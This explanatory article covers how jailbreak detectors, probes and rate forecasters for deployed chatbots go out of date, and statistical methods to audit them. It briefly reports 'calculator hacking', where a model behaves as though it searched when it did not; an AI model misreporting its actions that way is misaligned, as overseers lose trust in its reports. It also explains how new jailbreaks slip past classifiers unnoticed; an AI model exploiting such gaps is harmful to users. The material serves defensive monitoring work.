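# How risk estimators for deployed language models go out of date, and how to keep them current

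## What a risk estimator is and how it goes out of date

Companies that offer a language model to the public, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, need to know whether a particular conversation is harmful, so that software can stop it or a person can review it. They also need to know how often the model will misbehave across all its conversations after release. A *risk estimator* is any procedure, fitted to past data, that answers one of these questions with a probability or a rate.

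Risk estimators go out of date because they rely on past data. The people who use a chatbot change, and so do their requests, the tricks some of them try on it, the company's rules about what it may produce, and the underlying model. An estimator that isn't updated will keep producing numbers in the same format and at the same speed, but they will become less accurate. This loss of accuracy is called *staleness*. Its cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build the estimator and the data it now receives.

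### Two kinds of estimator

An *item scorer* scores one prompt, response or conversation at a time. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) presents one that detects jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a language model past its safety training. In the paper, a malicious prompt combines an exploit, such as a role-playing script, with a payload, the harmful request itself. The exploits it studies work with almost any payload, so people share and reuse them. The detector classifies each prompt as benign or malicious before the language model processes it, so the company can block prompts classified as malicious. Because the detector is a small classifier separate from the language model, the company can replace it as often as it likes, whereas retraining a large model is slow and expensive. Other item scorers use the model's response or its *activations*, the internal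 numbers it computes as it processes text. A small classifier trained on activations is called a *probe*.

A *rate forecaster* predicts how often a kind of misbehaviour will occur across all traffic, not whether it will occur in a particular conversation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the misbehaviours, and the count served as the forecast. One category was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences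 between their simulation and the live product, so it is a poor example of a forecast going out of date, but it does show how wrong a rate forecast can be.

An item scorer's *false negative rate* is the share of harmful items it misses, and its *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items it flags. Its *precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, a scorer that gives 10,000 prompts a 20% probability of being harmful is calibrated at that level if about 2,000 of them are harmful. A rate forecaster is calibrated if its forecast rate is close to the rate that later occurs. Williams and colleagues measure the gap between the two rates by dividing the larger by the smaller, so rates of 1.7 and 35.2 give an error of about 21 times.

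### What can shift

Write *x* for whatever the estimator reads and *y* for the correct label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The traffic of a given week is then a set of draws from a joint distribution *p(x, y)*, which factors in two ways:

*p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)*

The first version describes the mix of inputs and the rule that labels each one. The second describes how common harm is and what harmful and harmless items look like. Different events change different factors.

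*Covariate shift* is a change in *p(x)* while *p(y | x)* stays the same. Suppose a hospital gives its staff access to a chatbot, and nurses start asking about lethal doses of common drugs so that they can avoid them. These questions would have been just as harmless a year ago, but hardly any nurses were asking them then, so the estimator learned how "lethal dose" relates to risk from other users. An estimator that had learned the labelling rule perfectly would be unaffected. Real estimators are accurate where they had plenty of training examples and unreliable elsewhere, and their overall error is the average of the error at each input, weighted by how often that input occurs. Covariate shift changes the weights, so overall error rises if inputs the estimator handles badly become more common and falls if they become rarer.

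A newly invented jailbreak also belongs here, because it changes which malicious prompts people send but not the rule for labelling them. A labeller would have marked it as malicious even if shown it before it became popular.

*Prevalence shift* is a change in *p(y)*, the share of harmful items, while harmful items and harmless items each look the same as before. For example, an old jailbreak might appear in a popular video, and ten times as many people might paste in the same prompt that weekend. Piet and colleagues describe a process like this, in which users discover a jailbreak, promote it on social platforms and then adopt it at scale.

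*Concept shift* is a change in the correct label for the same input. Suppose a company decides that adults may now write explicit fiction with its chatbot. A story that the scorer was right to flag before the change is a false positive if the scorer flags it afterwards.

Piet and colleagues assume that no concept shift occurs, so the label of a given prompt stays fixed even if *p(x)* and *p(y)* change over time. (They also use "concept drift" more loosely, for changes in how users behave.) The assumption suits jailbreaks, since a script written in March to defeat safety training is still such a script in December. It would suit a scorer for medical advice or sexual content much less well, because the company can change what it allows at any time.

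Prevalence shift makes an estimator's probabilities inaccurate even if the rules settle the label of every prompt exactly, so that a viral jailbreak changes no labels. A scorer reduces each prompt to a single number, and some harmful and harmless prompts get the same number. When harmful prompts become more common, they make up a larger share of the prompts at every such score, so a prompt with that score is more likely to be harmful than before.

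A new version of the language model is a fourth source of staleness, which doesn't fit neatly into the formula because it changes what *x* is. It has little effect at first on a detector that reads only prompts, but a scorer that reads responses gets new kinds of input immediately, even if users keep typing exactly what they typed before. For example, if the old model refused bluntly and the new one gives a partial answer with warnings, a scorer that had learned to treat a blunt refusal as the mark of a safe exchange loses its most useful signal. The problem is worse for probes. A probe is essentially a list of weights, one for each number in the activations it reads. After the developer retrains the model, the number at a given position may represent an entirely different quantity, but the probe will still output a probability.

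New versions can also bring kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was counting. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a forecaster's list of categories drawn up for earlier models would not have included it. Versions also change often. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) lists eight launches of models or model features in ChatGPT between May 2024 and August 2025. It also mentions occasional updates to the model's weights and system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every query).

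### What a shift does to the numbers

The table shows how a classifier would handle 100,000 prompts if it caught 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless ones. These rates are invented but plausible.

| Situation | Harmful prompts | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of prompts are harmful | 1,000 | 950 | 495 | 66% |
| 0.1% of prompts are harmful | 100 | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
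| 1% are harmful, false positive rate doubles | 1,000 | 950 | 990 | 49% |

In both rows, the classifier catches the same share of harmful prompts and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones. But the share of flags that are correct falls from two in three to about one in six, so a company that automatically warned every flagged user would now mostly be warning innocent people.

The classifier flags 95% of harmful prompts and 0.5% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a prompt is harmful by 190. Starting odds of 1 to 99 become about 1.9 to 1, or a 66% probability. Starting odds of 1 to 999 become 0.19 to 1, or 16%. Reading a flag as "66% likely to be harmful" therefore assumes that harmful prompts are as common as they were last year. If they have become rarer, the 66% figure is miscalibrated, even though neither of the classifier's error rates has changed.

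The third row is covariate shift, which can double the false positive rate even when the classifier works as well as before for every established user. Suppose nurses, toxicologists and security testers start using the model and send a fifth of all harmless prompts. The classifier flags 3% of theirs because their work involves writing about poisons and break-ins. It still flags 0.5% of the other four fifths, so the overall rate rises to 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3%, which is 1%. A company that looked only at the overall rate would not learn that the extra false positives all fall on the new users.

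The two changes also need different remedies. After a pure prevalence shift, the scores still separate harmful from harmless prompts as well as before, so the company only needs to change how it interprets them. If the classifier confuses a toxicologist's prompts with a poisoner's, reinterpreting the scores doesn't correct the error.

### Users and uses do change

All this would be academic if chatbot traffic were stable. The best public evidence that it isn't comes from the developers' own usage studies.

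ChatGPT had almost 350 million weekly users two years after its launch in November 2022 and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than 1 billion users, without specifying a period. Growth alone would not harm an estimator, because it would raise the volume without changing the distribution, but the new users also differ from the old ones. In ChatGPT's first months, around 80% of active users whose first names allow a guess at gender had typically masculine names, and by June 2025 the share was 48%. People who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of active users, and relative growth is fastest in Africa and Asia, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The use of other languages is probably the main concern for an item scorer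 whose builders had mostly English examples.

What people ask for has also changed. Chatterji and colleagues classified a random sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% of usage to 24%, seeking information grew from 14% to 24%, and technical help dropped from 12% to around 5%. New features also affect usage. Requests involving images and other media jumped in April 2025 after ChatGPT gained a new image generator, then declined but stayed above their earlier level.

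Chatterji and colleagues attribute the move away from work mainly to changing habits within each group of users who signed up at the same time, rather than to the arrival of new users. OpenAI's later figures also suggest that habits change, since people who had been on ChatGPT for six months had tried twice as many distinct kinds of task as at the start. A company's risk estimators would therefore go out of date even if it accepted no new users.

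Usage also varies by country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its main title with the OpenAI paper, reports a work share of 18.5% in its Indian sample, compared with 27% worldwide. If India's share of traffic grows, the global mix of uses changes even if individual users keep using the model in the same way.

Anthropic's figures for Claude show how quickly some of these changes happen. The March 2026 report of its Economic Index, a series of studies of how people use Claude, compared November 2025 with February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations on Claude.ai, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Part of the drop in coursework came from students' winter break and should reverse. The newest report, from June, found that personal use rises from around 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to just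 under 50% at weekends (Anthropic, 2026). It also found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, as on an average day in May. Anthropic's earlier reports each drew on a sample of seven days. An estimator fitted to seven days of data reflects whatever was unusual about that week, and its accuracy may drop at the weekend and recover on Monday.

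The June report also describes a change in the form of Claude sessions, more and more of which are long tasks that the model carries out largely by itself. The median session that produces a blog post or article takes 13 exchanges in Claude's chat and Cowork products, but only one human prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for delegating programming and similar work. A scorer that learned to detect bad intent from how a user pushes and rephrases over many turns would have very little evidence to use in a session with one prompt.

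Estimators can also be out of date from the start. Outside researchers mostly lack access to live traffic, so they use public collections such as WildChat, a set of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to OpenAI's models. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compares the Australian part of WildChat with OpenAI's global figures. Self-expression, which covers chitchat, role play and talk about feelings, makes up 40.73% of non-work conversations in the WildChat sample and 10.98% in OpenAI's figures. The gap may partly reflect differences between Australian and global use, and partly the different dates of the data, but it is far too large to treat the public logs as representative of ChatGPT's current traffic.

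None of these studies measures the error of a risk estimator, so they can't show on their own that changes in usage made an estimator worse. An estimator's overall false positive rate is the average of its rates for each group or topic, weighted by each one's share of harmless traffic. Usage studies show roughly how those shares have changed, but not what the rates are. If an estimator wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages in every topic, its overall rate stays at 0.5% however the mix changes. If most of its false alarms came from programming questions, the decline of technical help in ChatGPT will have lowered its overall rate and made it look better.

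The studies also leave out many of the people a risk estimator is meant to catch. Chatterji and colleagues excluded banned accounts, deleted conversations, users who gave their age as under 18, and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. Those choices are reasonable in an economics paper, but they make the figures almost useless for estimating how common harmful requests are. A language model also assigned the topic labels. On 149 messages from WildChat, its agreement with the majority view of human annotators was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.47, which suggests that the task itself is hard and that small shifts between neighbouring topics may not be real. Anthropic calls the accurate classification of Claude's work a "moving target", and the description fits risk estimation too. Direct evidence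 of decay requires dated examples with trustworthy labels. Piet and colleagues had such examples, and found that an unchanged detector went from missing 0.2% of jailbreaks to missing 5.5% over nine months.

### Why nobody notices

Risk estimators rarely get feedback as quickly as a weather forecaster, who learns the next day whether a forecast of rain was right. Many of the estimators' judgements never receive any feedback.

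The correct label often depends on something outside the conversation. A question about door locks could come from a burglar or from somebody locked out, and the person seldom writes back to explain. Chatterji and colleagues had the same difficulty, though their categories were much more innocent. They write that because the categories concern what a user intends, "we never directly observe the ground truth". When the estimator has blocked a request, there is also no response to judge.

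Where labels are possible, collecting them costs money and raises privacy problems. Piet and colleagues assume that the defender does not know the true label of any incoming prompt, and they treat fresh human labelling as an expense to avoid. They would have preferred to test on a real provider's traffic, but privacy restrictions made that infeasible, so they assembled their data from public sources. Even inside OpenAI, nobody on Chatterji's team read any user messages.

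A rate forecast of how a model will behave after release can only be tested after release, when users have already encountered whatever it missed. The test is also only as accurate as the grader. Williams and colleagues use the same automated graders before and after release, and they acknowledge that these may be imperfect. If a grader overlooks some form of deception in the simulation, it will presumably overlook it in live traffic as well, and the forecast will match the measured rate even though both are too low.

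A company can track the number of flags every day without labels, but that number can stay almost the same while many more harmful prompts get through. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and the classifier catches 950 and misses 50. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads and raises the number of harmful prompts to 1,357. The classifier, which was not trained on anything like the new ones, catches only 70% of the total, which is again 950. It still flags about 490 harmless prompts, so the number of flags barely changes. Reviewers who check the flagged prompts still find that 66% are harmful, but the classifier now misses 407 harmful prompts instead of 50.

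To find the harmful prompts that the classifier missed, somebody has to read prompts that it passed, nearly all of which are harmless. A reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would find an average of 0.5 harmful prompts before the new jailbreak spread and about four afterwards.

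## The theory of estimating current risk from old and new labels

A company that wants to know how well its classifier works today usually has many old labelled prompts, far more new unlabelled traffic, and money for perhaps a few thousand new labels. The old labels are free to reuse, but they come from last year's traffic. The theory covers how much they can still contribute to an estimate of current risk and what information requires new labels.

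The quantity to estimate is the classifier's *risk*, which in statistics means its expected loss. Write *p* for the distribution of the old data and *q* for the distribution of today's traffic. Then

*R(f) = E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)]*

where *f(x)* is the classifier's output, *ℓ* is the loss from that output when the correct label is *y*, and *E_q* is the average over today's traffic. If every mistake counts as 1 and every correct output as 0, the risk is the error rate. A company that minds a missed harmful prompt twenty times as much as a false alarm can set the losses to 20 and 1. Putting *y* itself in place of the loss gives *θ*, the share of today's prompts that are harmful. A plain average over the old labels estimates these quantities under *p*, so it measures last year's risk.

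### Reweighting old labels

Under covariate shift, the company can correct the average by giving more weight to old examples of the kinds that have become more common. Summing over all pairs of *x* and *y*:

*E_q[ℓ] = Σ q(x) q(y | x) ℓ = Σ p(x) p(y | x) · (q(x) / p(x)) · ℓ = E_p[w(x) ℓ], where w(x) = q(x) / p(x)*

The middle step replaces *q(y | x)* with *p(y | x)*, then multiplies and divides by *p(x)*. Statisticians call this *importance weighting*. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) traces its use under covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

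The derivation needs two conditions. The replacement is valid only if the correct label for each input has not changed. A company that changes its content rules breaks this condition, but can restore it by having reviewers relabel the old examples under the new rules. The division is valid only if *p(x)* is above zero wherever *q(x)* is, so the old data must contain every kind of input that occurs today.

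Even when both conditions hold, unequal weights make the estimate less precise. Suppose a company has 10,000 old labels, of which 100 (1%) are for prompts from security testers, and testers now send 30% of traffic. Each tester's prompt gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.01 = 30, and each of the other 9,900 gets 0.70 / 0.99, or about 0.71. A hundred labels now determine 30% of the answer. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision:

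*n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²*

To derive the formula for effective sample size, suppose that each loss has variance *σ²*. The weighted average then has variance *σ² Σ w² / (Σ w)²*, and a plain average of *n* losses has variance *σ² / n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the formula. Here the weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 94,950, so the effective sample size is about 1,050. The 10,000 labels therefore estimate the risk about as precisely as a plain average of 1,050 losses would.

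Even 1,050 may be too high. The formula, from the survey statistician Kish, assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome, as *balance* (2023), a paper on survey-weighting software, points out. Classifiers tend to do worse on unfamiliar groups, which breaks that assumption. If the classifier gets 10% of the testers' prompts wrong and 1% of everyone else's, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 100 tester labels, and the 10,000 old labels are worth only about 440 fresh ones drawn at random.

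Real traffic also doesn't come sorted into groups, so the company has to estimate *w(x)* from the text of the prompts, and a few very large weights can outweigh all the others. According to *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017), the usual finite-sample guarantees require the average squared weight to be finite, which is often not the case in practice.

No weights can correct for a group that is absent from the old data, because there are no labels from that group to weight. Nothing in the calculation shows that the group is missing. If the old data had contained no testers, all 10,000 labels would get the same weight and the effective sample size would be the maximum of 10,000, but the estimate would describe only the other 70% of traffic. If the error rate on that part were 1%, the overall rate could be anywhere between 0.7% and 30.7%.

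### Correcting for a change in prevalence

After a prevalence shift, the company can correct the scores themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the formula. For two classes, if *s* is the old score and prevalence has moved from *θ₀* to *θ₁*, the corrected score is

*s′ = s · (θ₁ / θ₀) / [ s · (θ₁ / θ₀) + (1 − s) · (1 − θ₁) / (1 − θ₀) ]*

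The formula applies Bayes' rule twice, once to remove the old prevalence from the score, leaving the evidence in the prompt, and once to combine that evidence with the new prevalence. For example, if a prompt scored 0.50 when 1% of prompts were harmful and prevalence then falls to 0.1%, the numerator is 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.05, the other term in the denominator is 0.50 × 0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 0.505, and the corrected score is about 0.09. A company that acts on any prompt more likely than not to be harmful should therefore raise its threshold on the old scores from 0.50 to about 0.91.

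The formula needs the current prevalence, which the company usually doesn't know. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, show how to estimate it from unlabelled traffic. They imagine a pneumonia classifier trained in August, when 0.1% of patients had the disease, that suddenly labels 5% of patients as ill in January. The true rate need not be 5%, but the two numbers are linked:

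*share flagged = θ · TPR + (1 − θ) · FPR, and so θ = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)*

Here *TPR* is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags and *FPR* is its false positive rate, both measured on old labelled data not used in training. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives linear equations, one for each class the classifier can predict. The method requires that items within each class look the same as before, that the old data contain every class, and that the classifier's outputs differ enough between classes for the equations to have a unique solution. If these conditions hold, the classifier can be biased or badly calibrated. If it barely separates the classes, *TPR − FPR* is close to zero and small errors in the other numbers cause large errors in *θ*.

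Saerens and colleagues tested a version of this method against an iterative one, which corrects every score using a guess at the prevalence, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. They trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two artificial classes, then tested it on data in which one class made up 10%. On average, the iterative method estimated that class at 14.7% and the flag-based method at 18.1%. Correcting the scores with these estimates raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% and 93.1% respectively, close to the 94.0% that the true prevalence would have given. So a rough prevalence is often good enough for adjusting decisions. The results are much less encouraging for measuring a harm rate of 0.1%, because the estimates were too high by about half or more even though the experiment was designed to meet the method's main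 assumption.

Chatbot abuse often breaks that assumption because attackers change what harmful prompts look like. In the earlier example, a new jailbreak raised the number of harmful prompts from 1,000 to 1,357 in 100,000, while the number of flags barely changed. The share flagged afterwards is 1.443%, so the estimated prevalence is (1.443 − 0.5) / (95 − 0.5), or 1.0%. That was the correct prevalence before the jailbreak, so the estimate hasn't changed even though the number of harmful prompts has risen by more than a third. Small changes in harmless traffic can also distort the estimate. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, a rise in the false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6% doubles it.

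### Why unlabelled traffic can't settle the matter

Reweighting and prior correction each work under their own assumptions, and in general it is impossible to tell from the traffic which assumption holds. Suppose that flags double from 1,445 to 2,890 per 100,000 prompts. The mix of users may have changed, with 66% of flagged prompts still harmful. Or harmful prompts may have become more common, with the classifier still catching 95% of them and wrongly flagging 0.5% of harmless prompts.

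| Per 100,000 prompts | Covariate shift | Prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts flagged | 2,890 | 2,890 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 990 | 487 |
| Harmful prompts | 1,949 | 2,529 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 49 | 126 |

The company sees only the first row. If it assumes the wrong kind of shift, its estimates of false positives and misses will both be off by a factor of two or more.

Collecting more unlabelled traffic would not be enough to determine a classifier's current accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that even perfect knowledge of the old labelled distribution and of today's inputs does not determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier. Assumptions about the shift must also leave only one possible *q(y | x)*, the current distribution of labels given an input. Anyone who knew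 *q(y | x)* could also write down the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy this way is as hard as the classification problem itself. Therefore, no method can work for every kind of shift.

Garg and colleagues propose an estimator called Average Thresholded Confidence, which often works. If a classifier's error rate on old labelled data is 2%, the method finds the confidence level that 2% of those items fall below. The share of today's items below the same level, say 5%, is the estimate of today's error rate. The method assumes that errors and low confidence increase together.

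On most of the image datasets Garg and colleagues tested, the better version of the estimator was off by less than 5 percentage points on average, and they report that it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. Its errors were larger when the new data contained subgroups missing from the classifier's training data. Average errors ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points on four collections built to test this. The average error was 7.1 points on CivilComments, which consists of online comments labelled for toxicity and is the closest of their datasets to content moderation. Estimating a false positive rate of 0.5% requires far more precision.

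Jailbreaks are an especially bad case for an estimator that counts every prediction above a confidence threshold as correct. A successful jailbreak is often a prompt that the classifier confidently passes as harmless, so the estimator counts the mistake as a correct answer. A wave of such prompts could make the estimated error rate fall.

### Drawing and labelling an audit sample

Fresh labels avoid these assumptions if the company chooses the items to label at random. To draw an *audit sample*, it picks items from current traffic with known probabilities and has reviewers label them under the current rules. In a simple random sample of *n* items, every item has the same chance of being picked, and the estimate of prevalence is the harmful share of the sample. Its standard error is *√(θ(1 − θ) / n)*, where *θ* is the true prevalence. With 2,000 labels and a true prevalence of 1%, the 95%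 margin is ±0.44 percentage points.

That margin is unusable when the sample contains no harmful items, because the formula then gives an error of zero. The *rule of three* instead gives a 95% upper bound of about *3/n* when none of *n* items is harmful. If the true rate is *θ*, the chance of seeing no harmful item among *n* is *(1 − θ)ⁿ*, which falls to 5% when *nθ* is about 3. A reviewer who reads 1,000 passed prompts and finds none harmful can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.3% are harmful. If the classifier passed 98,600 prompts, there could be nearly 300 misses, six times the 50 that the company expected. Lowering the bound to 50 would require a sample of about 5,900 prompts with none harmful.

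The company can get more from each label by splitting traffic into strata, for example flagged and passed prompts, and drawing a separate random sample from each. If stratum *h* makes up a share *W_h* of traffic and a share *ȳ_h* of its sample is harmful, then

*θ̂ = Σ W_h ȳ_h, with variance Σ W_h² · ȳ_h(1 − ȳ_h) / n_h*

Flagged prompts are a small stratum with mixed labels, so labeling a moderate number of them removes much of the uncertainty. The remaining labels can go to the passed prompts.

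A stale scorer doesn't bias either kind of audit. Let *π_i* be the probability that the audit samples item *i*, and let *ξ_i* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The average value of *ξ_i* is *π_i*, so *ξ_i y_i / π_i* equals *y_i* on average, and the sum of these terms over all traffic equals the true total on average. This holds even if the company chooses the probabilities badly, as long as none of them is zero. Importance weights on old data also correct for unequal representation, but the company must guess how those data differ from today's. In an audit, it knows the weights because it set the sampling probabilities.

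Random selection protects the estimate only for items that can be selected. If deleted conversations, or those of users who have opted out of review, can't be selected, the estimate describes only the remaining traffic. Random selection also doesn't help if reviewers can't tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Combining audit labels with the scorer's predictions

A simple audit of 2,000 prompts ignores what the classifier predicted for the other 98,000. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two sources. They average the classifier's predictions over the *N* items of unlabelled traffic, then use the *n* audit labels to measure how far those predictions are off and subtract the difference:

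*θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x_j) − (1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)*

The first sum runs over all traffic and the second over the audit sample. The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the classifier is. Its 95% margin of error is *1.96 · √(σ²_{f−y} / n + σ²_f / N)*, where *σ²_{f−y}* is the variance of the classifier's errors and *σ²_f* is the variance of its predictions. When *N* is large, the first term dominates, so the margin is narrower than that of a simple audit if the errors vary less than the labels do. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula and call it the difference estimator.

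Suppose the classifier flags 1.44% of traffic in the week after the new jailbreak. A simple random audit of 2,000 prompts finds 10 that it wrongly flagged and 8 that it missed, so it overcounts by (10 − 8) / 2,000, or 0.10%. The corrected prevalence is 1.34%, give or take 0.42 points. Suppose the classifier flagged the same share the week before, but an audit of the same size found 10 wrong flags and only one miss. The corrected prevalence for that week would be 1.44 − 0.45, or about 1.0%. The corrected estimate therefore rises after the jailbreak even though the flagged share stays the same. But the two intervals overlap, so 2,000 labels a week are too few to establish that harm has increased from one week to the next. The jump from one miss to eight is a better sign that something is wrong with the classifier.

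The next table compares ways of using 2,000 labels in the two weeks. It shows the average estimate each would give and its 95% margin.

| Design | Before the jailbreak (true rate 1.00%) | After it (true rate 1.36%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, labels alone | 1.00% ± 0.44 | 1.36% ± 0.51 |
| The same sample plus predictions | 1.00% ± 0.33 | 1.36% ± 0.42 |
| 500 flagged and 1,500 passed prompts | 1.00% ± 0.13 | 1.36% ± 0.33 |
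| Every flagged prompt, no passed ones | 0.95%, no margin | 0.95%, no margin |

Staleness widens the margins of error in the first three designs but leaves the estimates centred on the true value. The last design resembles what many review teams do when they check only what the classifier flags. It produces the same exact-looking number in both weeks, which is about a third too low after the jailbreak.

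Adding the predictions makes the estimate less precise than using the audit labels alone if the classifier has become so bad that its errors vary more than the labels themselves. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by multiplying the predictions by a factor *λ*, chosen from the data. Setting *λ = 0* removes the predictions from the estimate, and *λ = 1* gives the original formula.

The audit labels must also be new to the classifier. If the company has trained the classifier on them, its errors on those labels will look too small, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the resulting intervals are too narrow. Audit labels are often the best training data a company has, so it may want to train on them too. It can use this week's labels for both purposes if it estimates risk with them before retraining the classifier, then tests the retrained classifier on next week's sample.

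### Choosing which prompts to label

Reviewers learn little from labelling a prompt that the classifier was bound to get right. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, therefore give each item its own chance *π(x)* of receiving a label. Their estimator for *n* items of traffic is

*θ̂ = (1/n) Σ [ f(x_i) + (y_i − f(x_i)) · ξ_i / π(x_i) ]*

Every item contributes its prediction. An item that gets a label also contributes its error, which the formula scales up to stand for similar items without labels. The variance is

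*(1/n) · ( Var(y) + E[ (y − f(x))² · (1/π(x) − 1) ] )*

A mistake on an item with a small *π(x)* therefore adds a lot of variance to the estimate. For a fixed number of labels, the best rule makes *π(x)* proportional to the typical size of the error at *x*. Nobody knows that size in advance, so for two classes Zrnic and Candès use the classifier's uncertainty, which is highest when its score is 0.5 and zero when the score is 0 or 1. If *π(x)* is the same for every item, the formula reduces to prediction-powered inference. In the best case among their experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method needed over 80% fewer labels than a classical analysis.

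*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) stresses that those savings depend on the classifier being unsure where it is wrong. A stale risk estimator is often confident in its mistakes. Suppose the classifier is so sure the 407 harmful prompts it misses are harmless that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being labeled. In about two weeks out of three, the sample will contain none of them. The estimate for those weeks will be too low, and the margin of error will be too narrow because the company calculates it from the same sample. In most of the other weeks, the sample will contain one miss, which counts as 1,000, so the estimate will be far too high. The estimates are right on average over the long run, but any one week's estimate can mislead the people who have to act on it.

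Zrnic and Candès limit the problem by mixing the uncertainty-based probabilities with uniform ones. If half of a budget of 2,000 labels goes to uniform sampling from 100,000 prompts, every prompt has at least a 1% chance of being labeled, and the sample will contain about four of the 407 misses on average. A company that expects attackers to adapt should probably use more than half of its budget for uniform sampling. Uniform sampling finds misses where the classifier's uncertainty is low, though it looks wasteful in weeks when nothing new has happened.

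Zrnic and Candès also give a sequential version, in which the classifier can learn from audit labels as they arrive. It stays valid because the classifier scores each item and sets the probability of labeling it before learning from that item's label.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted audit that Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, runs every day to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. An item's chance of being sampled rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the company's safety models. A small constant added to the score ensures that low-scoring items can still be sampled, and unscored items get a middling score so that new content isn't left out. The estimate then divides each sampled item's contribution by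 its chance of selection. The same sample provides separate estimates by country, part of the site and age of content. If the risk scores drift, Dobi and colleagues expect wider intervals rather than bias. This is right for the average over many samples, but in some weeks the sample may still miss the new material altogether. They also track the effective sample size, which shrinks when the weights become too uneven.

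### When a language model does the labelling

Pinterest can afford a daily audit because a language model labels the sample. Dobi and colleagues report that this is about 15 times as fast as using only human reviewers and costs less than a tenth as much. But a language model used this way, usually called a *judge*, makes errors. If the true prevalence is *θ*, and the judge catches a share *r* of violations and wrongly marks a share *e* of acceptable items as violations, the measured prevalence is *rθ + e(1 − θ)*.

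When violations are rare, false alarms can make up most of what a judge marks. If the true prevalence is 0.1%, a judge that catches 90% of violations (*r*) and wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable items (*e*) would measure a prevalence of 0.19%. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. If false alarms become too large a share of the measured rate, it can calculate *(measured rate − e) / (r − e)*. Lipton and colleagues apply the same correction to flags, and epidemiologists call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Measuring *r* and *e* still requires human labels, and many of them when the harm is rare. By the rule of three, showing that a judge wrongly marks fewer than 0.1% of acceptable items requires testing it on about 3,000 such items with no false alarms.

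Measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them would take less work. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the corrected estimate stays unbiased when the data shift, under an assumption about the judge that it calls mild and realistic. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that, under this assumption, the judge's answer may depend only on whether the response is correct, and not, for example, on which model wrote it.

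Fiedler tested the assumption on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using two small language models to answer them and two larger ones to judge the answers. He scored each judge by *J*, the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. If the correction uses one set of error rates for both models, any difference between the judge's actual error rates on each model's answers biases the comparison in proportion to 1/*J*. In the worse of the two subjects he studied in detail, the corrected figures put the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

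These judges were much weaker than any a company would want to rely on for safety, and they were tested on exam answers rather than harmful conversations. But a company makes the same comparison when it replaces its language model and asks whether misbehaviour has become more common. If the judge is less accurate on the new model's responses, using error rates measured on the old model's responses can make a safer model look more dangerous, or the reverse.

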